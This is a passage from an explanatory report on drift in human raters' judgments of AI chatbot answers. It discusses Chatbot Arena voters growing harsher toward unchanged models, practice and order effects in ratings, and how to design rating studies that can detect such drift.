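The correlation was weaker again in the second survey, and the team attributes this to drift. Some weakening would happen even without drift, because the judge had picked the six ideas it rated highest, so its ratings of them differed little. It is harder to predict which of six similar ideas people will prefer than to tell good ideas from bad ones.

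### Unchanged chatbots, harsher verdicts

Chatbot Arena has far more data, though less control over what people rate. On this public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two models, and votes for the first answer, the second, a tie or "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Visitors compare the answers with each other when they choose any of the first three options, but with whatever standard they have in mind when they choose "both are bad".

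Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs in which both models were *frozen*, meaning that either the company had published a dated version it promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, or the model's weights were public and fixed. They compared each pair with itself at different times, so it doesn't matter that weak models were common in 2023 and strong ones in 2024.

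Their model of a vote is simple. Each answer has a quality as the voter perceives it, and the voter has a threshold for what is acceptable. If the better answer falls below the threshold, the vote is "both are bad". Otherwise the better answer wins. Suppose the two answers are worth 6 and 5:

| | Better answer | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early voter | 6 | 5 | First answer wins |
| Voter with a higher threshold | 6 | 7 | Both are bad |
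| Voter who notices more faults | 4 | 5 | Both are bad |

The first answer is better in all three rows. A voter who would have chosen it in 2023 may reject both answers in 2024 without having changed her mind about which is better. Closer reading could also lower a voter's opinion of both answers, to 4 and 3 in the last row, and the data can't distinguish this from a higher threshold because the vote is the same. Chen and colleagues call both kinds of voter "pickier".

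These are the average changes for the same pair of models, in percentage points per month:

| | May 2023 to August 2024 | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" averaged about 17 percent of votes, so a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month is large. The rise also appears without any statistical model. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, with the two sets of votes about five months apart. The "both are bad" share rose in every pair, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent on average.

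The rise was uneven. It was slower, at 1.10 points a month, for the few pairs that people judged over at least six months. On the same pairs, "both are bad" also jumped by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and by 8.7 points on 7 August 2024, when the number of daily votes rose by almost a third. Together these jumps are about as large as the trend's 14-point total for 2024, though smaller drops at other times partly offset them. People don't usually raise their standards that much overnight, so the August jump probably came from new visitors or new kinds of question. Without that last week, the rise is still 1.56 points a month.

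### Why the comparisons held steady

In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. The 95 percent interval for the change is −1.9 to +1.9 points. This is expected if people need a remembered standard to decide whether an answer is acceptable, but not to choose between two answers in front of them.

It doesn't follow automatically from the threshold model. Suppose that 80 out of 100 votes pick a winner. In 60 of them at least one answer is very good, and the stronger model wins 70 percent of the time. In the other 20 both answers are mediocre and it wins half the time, which gives it

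(60 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.50) / 80 = 65 percent

of the wins overall. If voters now start rejecting mediocre answers, those 20 votes become "both are bad" and the stronger model's share goes up to 70 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. A flat share therefore means either that the lost votes were much like the remaining ones or that something else pulled the share back down. Voters might have become a little worse at telling good answers from bad, for example.

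In 2023, the share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and then settled about 5 points below where it had started. The evidence for stable comparisons comes only from 2024, but people cast 92 percent of the votes that year.

The share also combines votes on well over a thousand pairs, and as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, changes in individual pairs could cancel out. If voters gradually tired of flattery, a strong model that flatters would lose votes to a weaker, candid one, while a strong, candid model would gain votes against a weaker one that flatters. The overall share might hardly move. Researchers studying advice would want to know about this kind of change, which is closer to the exposure effects discussed earlier than to a rising threshold.

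### Voters who came back

Average verdicts could become harsher without any individual changing, for example if early visitors were forgiving enthusiasts and later ones were sceptics. Chen and colleagues therefore followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. For the same voter, "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.90 points a month. Among voters who had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though that figure is based on 1,292 voters and could plausibly be anything from 1.0 to 3.6.

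Later newcomers were also harsher. Counting only each voter's first recorded vote, "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. As far as the records show, these voters had not yet spent time on the site, so something else made them harsher. They may have been using better chatbots at work, or they may have been a different sort of person.

People did not judge more harshly after seeing a strong model in the previous round. The platform chose which models people saw, so this result is closer to an experiment than anything else in the study. For each 100 rating points added to the previous round's better model, the share of "both are bad" verdicts changed by −0.11 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.3 to +0.07. (A model rated 100 points above another is expected to score 64 percent against it.) By contrast, the verdicts of Temkit's model judges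 seemed to depend on earlier ones.

Across months, when the average rating of Arena's models rose by 100 points, "both are bad" votes rose by 7.3 points. If the effects of single rounds add up, and each is at most 0.07 points, a voter would need more than 100 rounds with stronger models to shift that far, but the average voter took part in fewer than four. So seeing better models on Arena itself can't explain much of the long-term rise. If better models are responsible, people must have encountered them elsewhere.

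### Removing the drift with frozen references

Whatever caused the rise, a platform may want to remove it before judging a particular model. Chen and colleagues tested a correction on 18 frozen models with many votes. For each model, they took the month-to-month change in how often voters chose "both are bad" on pairs that included it, and subtracted the change on pairs that did not.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15 to 22 percent for one model's pairs between January and June, and by 6 points for other models' pairs. The corrected rise is 7 − 6 = 1 point. Zhang's team used the same subtraction with one idea per person. Here the correction uses thousands of votes on many pairs, so it adds much less noise.

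Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average decline was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still appeared to be getting significantly worse. A company that saw its model's approval fall in 2024 might have looked for a fault that didn't exist.

The correction also matters for models that change. A typical Arena model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across Arena was 20.6 percent in August 2024, compared with 19.4 percent in May 2023. Training data has the same problem, because a developer who pools "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both years teaches a model two different standards.

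Whether to remove the drift depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. Comparing the advice of this year's assistant with last year's requires a fixed standard, while measuring whether people are satisfied today requires keeping the higher standard they now apply. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both.

### Whether the voters really changed

The correction worked, so the change must have been common to nearly all the models. The cause could be the voters, but it could also be harder questions, which would affect every model at once.

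The most serious doubt about the study is that the questions may have changed, which can't be checked because the data include neither the questions nor the answers. Suppose a riddle that most chatbots get wrong starts to circulate. Regular visitors try it, so the same voters reject more answers than before. Newcomers who have seen it online try it first, so they reject more answers too. Because all the models fail, rejections rise for all of them, while the stronger model still wins as often on other questions. This would produce most of the pattern even if no one's standards had changed.

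The data include some features of each question, such as its language, its length and whether a language model tagged it as complex or as requiring problem-solving. Adjusting for these features lowers the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. The rise is still 1.30 for easy questions in English, but these might well include short riddles. The best available test uses questions that many people asked. It gives a rise of 1.61 points, but the interval runs from −0.3 to 3.5, so the test is inconclusive.

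Chen and colleagues also calculated how strong the influence of unrecorded features would have to be to explain the whole trend. Their main estimate is 36 times as strong as that of the recorded features, assuming that a complete description of the questions would explain 2.6 percent of the variation in votes. The recorded features already explain 2.0 percent. If a complete description could explain 10 percent, the estimate drops to 2.7 times, which is much less reassuring.

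The models may also have changed, because the company running a fixed model can still alter its standing instructions or limit the length of its answers. Of 40 frozen models that the team checked, only 8 gave answers of stable length. In overlapping months of 2024, answers from llama-3-70b-instruct got longer by about 6 percent a month, while those from claude-3-opus got shorter by about 3 percent. Changes in the questions alone would probably have moved both lengths in the same direction, so some models may have been running under different settings. Among the stable models, the drift is smaller but still 1.16 points a month.

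Arena identifies voters by network address, so an office full of colleagues may count as one voter, and someone who votes from home and from work may count as two. If a company's enthusiasts tried the site in January and its sceptics followed in May, the data would show a single voter becoming harsher. This could explain some of the within-voter rise, though it would be odd for harsher voters to replace more lenient ones at so many addresses.

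Even if the voters did become pickier, they may not have become pickier about advice. Arena's visitors ask about anything, including code and mathematics, where they can sometimes check the answer. Advice might be a small part of the total. If it made up 6 percent, as in Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations, and verdicts on it hadn't changed, a rise of 1.82 points a month on everything else would produce the 1.71 points observed.

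The trend can't continue at the same rate indefinitely, because starting from the 23.3 percent in the fourteen long-running pairs, it would pass 100 percent in less than four years. The data end in August 2024. Much better models have come out since then, but nobody has published a comparable analysis of how people now judge the old ones.

### Judges who became more generous

In an older study, *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (O'Connor and Cheema, 2018), scores moved in the opposite direction, rising as people repeatedly judged the same kind of thing.

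Their first case was the television show *Dancing with the Stars*, in which three judges scored celebrities' dancing. Over 20 seasons and 5,511 scores, the judges' averages rose season by season. The dancers may have improved too, but the University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* reports that guest judges' scores showed no such rise, and that the trend remained after allowing for the professional partners' experience. In a second case, university teachers gave higher grades the more often they had taught a course, with the average rising from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings.

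Neither case holds the work fixed, and teachers could have other reasons to grade generously, such as wanting fewer complaints. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes a third study that avoids these problems. Over two weeks, 168 students rated ten short stories, one a day, in random order. No student read the same story twice, but the random order meant that later stories were on average as good as earlier ones. Students still tended to rate each story higher than the one before. They said that rating had become easier and more enjoyable, but they did not think they had become more generous.

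O'Connor and Cheema explain this by saying that practice makes judging easier, and judges mistake that ease for a sign that the work is good. In a fourth study, people who found rating easier as they went on also gave higher scores, which supports this explanation. But the researchers appear to have measured the feeling of ease without varying it, so people might have found the stories easier to rate because they were enjoying them more. Other researchers have also had trouble replicating effects of this kind.

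The story experiment shows that random order doesn't make scores from different times comparable, though it would keep a comparison between two authors' stories fair. If a team rates last year's assistant in its first week of rating and this year's in its second, the newer assistant benefits from the raters' extra week of practice.

### What could push standards up or down

The studies differ in so many ways that their opposite results don't contradict each other. Several explanations could account for the difference, and researchers have tested some of them better than others:

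| Possible cause | Effect on scores | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People get used to better work elsewhere | Lower | Fits Arena, but nobody recorded what voters had used |
| Rating gets easier with practice | Higher | Tested with short stories, though ease was only measured |
| Raters learn where to look for faults | Lower | Untested; Arena can't separate it from a higher threshold |
| A repeated item becomes familiar | Probably higher | One small check with scientists, inconclusive |
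| Different people do the rating | Either | Tested on Arena, but by network address |
| The questions get harder | Lower | Partly tested on Arena, without the questions themselves |

Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, that people judge a thing against what they have come to expect from others like it. Chatbots improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, while short stories did not improve in the same way during the two weeks in which students were reading them. If this explanation is right, ratings of unchanged products should fall fastest in the markets that improve fastest, but nobody seems to have tested that. On Arena, the average quality of the models rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

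Practice seems to affect Arena voters and students differently. In the same month, Arena voters with at least ten earlier votes chose "both are bad" 2.56 points more often than less experienced ones, whereas practice made the students more generous. Experienced voters may have been harsher to begin with, but the tasks also differ in what people can learn from them. An Arena visitor writes the question, often knows something about the answer, and can find out over time what chatbots get wrong, while a student reading an unfamiliar story has nothing to check it against.

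A more mundane possibility is that newcomers to Arena overlook the "both are bad" button or don't know what it is for. If they had been using "tie" instead, ties should have become rarer as people learned about the button, but they didn't. Newcomers might instead have been picking the less bad answer when they disliked both.

More than one of these effects can work on the same person. Suppose practice adds 0.02 points to a rater's scores with each session, while better assistants elsewhere take off 0.1 points a month. Someone who rates advice once a week, or about four times a month, changes by

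4 × 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.02 points a month

and someone who does it every working day changes by

20 × 0.02 − 0.1 = +0.30 points a month.

The first rater appears steady and the second appears increasingly lenient, although the same two effects act on both. The figures are invented, and no study has measured either effect for advice. If a developer switched from occasional volunteers to full-time raters, an assistant's scores could therefore rise for months without any change in its advice.

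## How to design a rating study that can detect changes in its raters

An evaluator can detect most changes in her raters if she plans for them before collecting any ratings. Suppose she wants to know whether assistant A or assistant B gives better advice about work and family, including the question about leaving a job to care for a father. She recruits 400 raters. Each reads ten situations and picks the better of A's and B's replies to each one. In two of the ten, the rater also scores a frozen reference, R, a reply that stays the same in every later round.

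### Choosing the situations and the raters

The evaluator should draw the situations at random from real requests and fix the share of each topic before she sees any replies. Otherwise the mix may happen to favour one assistant. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people scored ten chatbots' answers to the same 62 questions by comparing each with an expert-written reference answer. The "drift" in the title is the distance between the two answers, not a change in the raters, and 0 percent is a perfect match. Claude averaged 47.0 percent and Gemini 49.4, but Gemini did badly on the 12 questions about professional knowledge. Without those questions, Gemini would average 41.4 percent and Claude 47.3, putting Gemini ahead.

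The number of situations matters as well as the mix. If A's share of wins varies between situations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ten situations leave a standard error of at least

15 / √10 = 4.7 points

however many people judge each one. With a hundred situations this drops to 1.5 points. The cost is more preparation and fewer opinions on each situation. The evaluator's 4,000 comparisons would give her 40 per situation instead of 400.

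She should also decide before recruiting what counts as expertise, and then check that raters have it. She can look up a doctor's licence. There may be no such record for a careers coach, but a short test on situations where experienced coaches agree would screen out some people who only claim the job. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, six of the 47 participants worked in healthcare and five in law, yet everyone scored every question, so most ratings of the healthcare and law answers came from people outside those fields. The reference answers partly made up for this, but there is no reference answer for advice about a father.

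Vetted experts are expensive and scarce, so each usually has to judge more replies, which increases fatigue and exposure. The evaluator can also give some of the situations to ordinary readers to find out whether expertise changes the result enough to justify these drawbacks.

### Preparing the replies and training the raters

Raters should not know which assistant wrote a reply or collect the replies themselves. Aledhari and colleagues had participants themselves paste the questions into the ten chatbots and later rate the answers with the names removed. Anyone who read an answer while copying it could have remembered which chatbot wrote it. The evaluator should instead save one reply from each assistant to each situation, so that all raters judge the same text.

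If she wants to compare the content of the advice, she can ask both assistants for plain paragraphs of about the same length, so that headings and length don't decide the result. Raters may still recognise an assistant's style. However, people who use the assistants will see the headings, so she could show a random quarter of the raters the original formatting to find out how much it matters. This would make the main result less precise.

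Scored examples give raters a common idea of what a 3 or a 6 means. Aledhari and colleagues had each participant work through five practice questions with scored answers, discuss them in a group, and match the experts' scores at least 80 percent of the time before starting. In the main study the intraclass correlation was 0.84, and differences in severity accounted for about 9 percent of the variation. The psychiatrists described earlier agreed far less after 90 minutes of training. The higher agreement in Aledhari's study is probably due more to the reference answers than to the training, because participants only had to judge how closely one text matched another.

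High agreement among raters doesn't show that their shared standard is good. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, averaged about 1.8 out of 5 on the mathematics questions, where a 2 means that the answer "fails to capture the substance of the reference answer". GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have got most of the mathematics wrong, so the participants may have learned to penalise correct answers that differed from the reference.

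For advice, the evaluator should therefore train raters only on points that she can defend, for example that a reply which overlooks a medical emergency cannot score above 2. Neither A nor B should write the practice replies, or raters will start the session already used to one assistant's style. Five examples are also a weak test, because someone who would match the experts 60 percent of the time in the long run has a one-in-three chance of matching at least four of the five.

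### Balancing the order and limiting the session

If A's reply always came first, the evaluator could not separate A's quality from the effect of coming first. A *Latin square* solves this by giving each source every position equally often. For A, B and the frozen reference R, it looks like this:

| | Read first | Read second | Read third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | R |
| Group 2 | B | R | A |
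| Group 3 | R | A | B |

If raters become stricter with each reply, this now lowers the scores of all three sources equally across the groups. But A comes directly after R in two of the groups, and B never does. If R is a weak reply from an old model, it may make A look better by contrast. Adding the same three orders in reverse (R B A, A R B and B A R) removes this advantage, because each source then follows every other source equally often. Software can assign all six orders with no extra effort. Balancing even ten sources this way takes only ten of the 3.6 million possible orders.

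The order of the situations needs to rotate too, so that each appears equally often in every position from first to tenth. Temkit gave model judges items in a fixed order, with the clearly good ones first and the clearly bad ones last. The share of rejections rose from 7 percent at the third position to 100 percent by the fourteenth. Because the later items were worse, the test could not show whether earlier verdicts influenced later ones. When Temkit interleaved good and bad items, there was no clear trend.

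A limit on session length protects against fatigue only if it is low enough to stop people who would otherwise continue. Aledhari and colleagues told participants to rate at most 60 answers per session. Their participants spent about 60 hours on 620 answers, or nearly six minutes per answer. At that rate, 60 answers would have taken almost six hours, but most people reported working one to four hours a day, so the limit probably affected hardly anyone.

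The evaluator's raters each read 22 replies. In the second persona-collapse study, raters took a median of 22 minutes to rate 16 replies, and at that pace 22 replies would take about half an hour. If R appeared in all ten situations, the session would last about 41 minutes. Very short sessions are wasteful because every new rater has to be trained. Ten minutes of training takes up a quarter of the paid time if it precedes a 30-minute session, and 40 percent if it precedes a 15-minute one.

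### Hidden repeats

Showing raters the same item twice without telling them is the most direct way to measure whether they are consistent. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in natural language processing (NLP) papers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches. In each batch, 40 items from early in the sequence appeared again later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other did so for 67.

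The 76 and 84 percent figures are less impressive than they sound because both annotators found most uses legitimate. The published agreement statistics imply that they would have agreed with each other on about 68 percent of items by chance. The repeats still show that neither annotator's label can be treated as a fixed opinion.

To find drift, the evaluator also needs to know the direction of the changes. The less consistent annotator changed 19 labels. If all 19 changes were between "legitimate" and "annoying", at least 15 would have to go the same way for the shift to be statistically significant. A split of 14 to 5 would fall just short, despite a net shift of 9 items in 80, or 11 percentage points. Eighty repeats are enough to measure consistency but too few to detect moderate drift.

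There were other signs of drift in this study. The annotator who changed more labels reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and labeled no uses from 2019 papers annoying in the first batch but four in the second. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that random order makes such a change affect all sources alike, so comparisons between sources are safer than the rates themselves. That is true if the annotators became more irritable in general, but not if they became sensitive to something more common in recent papers.

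Repeats are harder to hide in a study of advice. A rater will probably recognise the woman with the sick father half an hour later, whereas nobody remembers one use of "rather than" among a thousand. The evaluator could instead invite 100 of her raters back after two weeks and hide two old comparisons among eight new ones, giving her 200 repeats. If raters changed their choice in 60 of them, she would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a net shift of about 11 points towards one assistant. This would take 100 extra sessions, and the raters who come back may be unusually patient.

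### Giving the same replies to two raters

When a few experts share a large amount of rating, a change in who rates can look like a change in the advice. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), such a change almost completely hid an improvement. The study used 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI system conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked on every batch. Another joined in May, took about half of each batch from then on, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower.

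| | Result |
|---|---|
| Variation in scores explained by the batch | 1.4% |
| Variation explained by the batch and the reviewer | 16.2% |
| Monthly trend, uncorrected | +0.002 standard deviations |
| Monthly trend, corrected for the reviewer | +0.102 standard deviations |

Between early May and August, the corrected score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the stricter reviewer's arrival lowered the uncorrected averages by 0.34, so they showed little progress.

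The gap between the reviewers varied from item to item, so subtracting one number for strictness would not have corrected every item on the form. They differed by 1.40 standard deviations on delays, where they had to decide how long a pause was too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter overall also reported fewer critical failures, 2.0 percent against 5.0 percent. Most questions about advice, such as how supportive a reply is, are matters of degree, so raters are likely to disagree more on them. The evaluator can replace some with questions about whether a reply does something specific, such as "Does the reply mention that a relative could share the care?", but she then has to think of the important points beforehand, as the doctors who wrote HealthBench's criteria did.

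Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on every batch. In their data, the reviewers mostly scored different recordings from the same batch, so the correction assumes that neither got harder recordings than the other. This assumption is unnecessary if two raters score the same replies. Double-rating a fifth of the replies adds a fifth to the cost of rating. The double rating has to continue in every round, because the gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more variation than chance would easily explain.

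The evaluator doesn't need to arrange overlap among her 400 raters, because 40 of them already judge each situation. Overlap matters more if she later hires five psychiatrists as raters.

### Writing down the analysis first

Before collecting ratings, the evaluator should write down which question will decide the result, for example "Which reply would help this person more over the next six months?" She should also state whom she will exclude, how large a difference between A and B would matter, and how she will test for change during a session. This keeps her from trying several analyses and reporting the most interesting one. In the study of research ideas described earlier, the rise in scores was significant under only one of eight ways of handling outliers.

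The plan takes perhaps a day to write, and she can still explore the data afterwards. Zamaraeva and colleagues committed several predictions to their code repository before running the tests, and said that another hypothesis had come from reading the labelled data. Readers can then give the two kinds of result different weight.

### Testing for an exposure effect

The simplest test compares the first judgments with the last. Suppose that 400 people make their first comparison between A and B and a separate 400 make their tenth. A win share near 50 percent has a variance of about 0.25 per judgment, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

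√(0.25 / 400 + 0.25 / 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times as large as its standard error, and here an effect of that size is 10 percentage points. If A wins 60 percent of first comparisons and 50 percent of tenth ones, the evaluator will probably detect the change. If A drops only to 55 percent, she has about a 30 percent chance of detecting it, and she would need about 1,600 people at each position to raise that chance to 80 percent.

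Her 400 raters each make all ten comparisons, so the same people can supply both the first and the last. If a person's first and tenth choices are unrelated, the standard error is again 3.5 points, with half as many people. Fitting a straight line through all ten positions does better still:

0.5 / √(400 × 82.5) = 0.00275 per position, or 2.5 points from first to tenth

where 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the positions from their midpoint. She could then detect a total change of about 7 points, provided that it is steady. If preferences change after two comparisons and then level off, a straight line describes them badly, so she should also publish the results for each position.

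For scores out of 7, the source × position term is the change in A's lead over B. Suppose A's average falls from 5.5 on the first situation to 4.7 on the tenth, while B's falls from 5.0 to 4.8:

(4.7 − 4.8) − (5.5 − 5.0) = −0.6

Tiredness could also cause such a change. The evaluator can rule it out with the randomised test described earlier. One group of 400 compares A with B nine times, another group compares replies from assistants with other styles nine times, and everyone then makes the same tenth comparison. Both groups have done the same amount of work, so tiredness can't explain a difference in their final choices. The test is inefficient for comparing A with B, since nine tenths of the other group's judgments contribute nothing to that comparison.

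### Correcting scores for the order of replies

Raters must score the first reply before they know how good the others are. Wang and Pananjady (2022) studied this in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* by showing people circles one at a time and asking them to rate, from 1 to 10, how large each was compared with all the circles they would see. Five large circles averaged 8.99 among people who had just seen five small ones, and 6.78 among people who had already seen the same large ones once.

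Wang and Pananjady propose a formula for this behaviour. If r is an item's rank among the items seen so far, counting up from the worst, then the item in position t gets a score of

r / (t + 1)

plus some random error. Suppose a rater reads five replies in which the worst comes first and the second worst comes last. Without errors, the scores between 0 and 1 would be:

| Position | True rank (1 = worst) | Rank so far | Score |
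|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The fifth reply has the lowest score, although the first reply is worse. The rater gave the first a middling score because there was nothing to compare it with, then marked the fifth down after seeing three good replies. People did the same when they rated circles. Of 50 people who saw circles in this order, 25 correctly remembered that the last was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given the last a lower score.

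To correct the list, a program takes each reply in turn, multiplies its score by t + 1, rounds the result to the nearest possible rank, and inserts the reply at that rank. For the fifth reply, 0.33 × 6 ≈ 2, so the program places it second from the bottom, above the first reply, which puts the list in the right order.

This method assumes that raters judge each reply only against those they have already seen, give higher scores to better-ranked replies, and make errors that are unrelated from one reply to the next. Fatigue could easily violate the last assumption. Raters also bring earlier experience, which the method can represent as n₀ imaginary earlier items. This changes the formula to r / (n₀ + t + 1), but someone has to estimate n₀. If raters have already read hundreds of chatbot replies, a few more hardly change their scale, and the correction has little effect.

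The method also assumes that the true order stays the same throughout the session. It can correct for a rater who is still learning the scale, but not for one who has come to prefer B because she is bored with A's formula. Wang and Pananjady tested it on simulated data and on circles, whose true order is known. An evaluator of advice could report corrected scores alongside the originals and be wary of any conclusion that depends on the correction.

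### Changes that all raters share

Double rating can show that one rater is stricter than another, but not that both have become stricter since last year. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both of their reviewers had changed in the same way, the data would look the same as if the interviewing system had changed. The evaluator needs something fixed to tell these two cases apart, so she included R.

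Two scores from each of 400 raters make 800 scores in every round. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, the change in R's average from one year to the next has a standard error of about

1.4 × √(1/800 + 1/800) = 0.07 points

or somewhat more, because each rater supplies two. She could detect a change of a little over 0.2 points, and R takes up only 2 of the 22 replies that each rater reads. She should use several frozen replies and avoid any that cite deadlines or benefit rules. If the law on family leave changes, a reply that was right last year deserves a lower score this year, and that isn't rater drift.

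A fixed item becomes more important if she expands the study to many assistants and tries to save money. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) recommends spending most of the ratings on the models that are currently ahead, because a precise score for the worst one is unnecessary. One of the paper's methods picks each model with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With four assistants, the leader gets 48 percent of the ratings and the others get 24, 16 and 12 percent. According to the paper, the 2026 round of WMT, a machine translation competition, already allocates human ratings dynamically.

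They warn that raters who see better and better work may adjust their standards. If the four assistants deserve average scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3, raters under this scheme read replies that deserve 5.1 on average, compared with 4.5 if all four appeared equally often. The higher-scoring assistants also get more of their ratings late in the study, so a rising standard would lower their averages the most and make the gaps between assistants look smaller than they are. Zouhar and colleagues offer a statistical model that accounts for item difficulty but has no term for the rater or the date.

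The size of this effect for advice is uncertain. Five large circles lowered people's scores by more than two points, while Chatbot Arena's voters did not become detectably harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous round. Arena's voters may have had firmer expectations of chatbots than people had of circles on a screen. The evaluator can avoid relying on either result by showing R at a steady rate throughout and comparing each assistant's scores with those R received in the same week, although this uses some of the ratings she had hoped to save.
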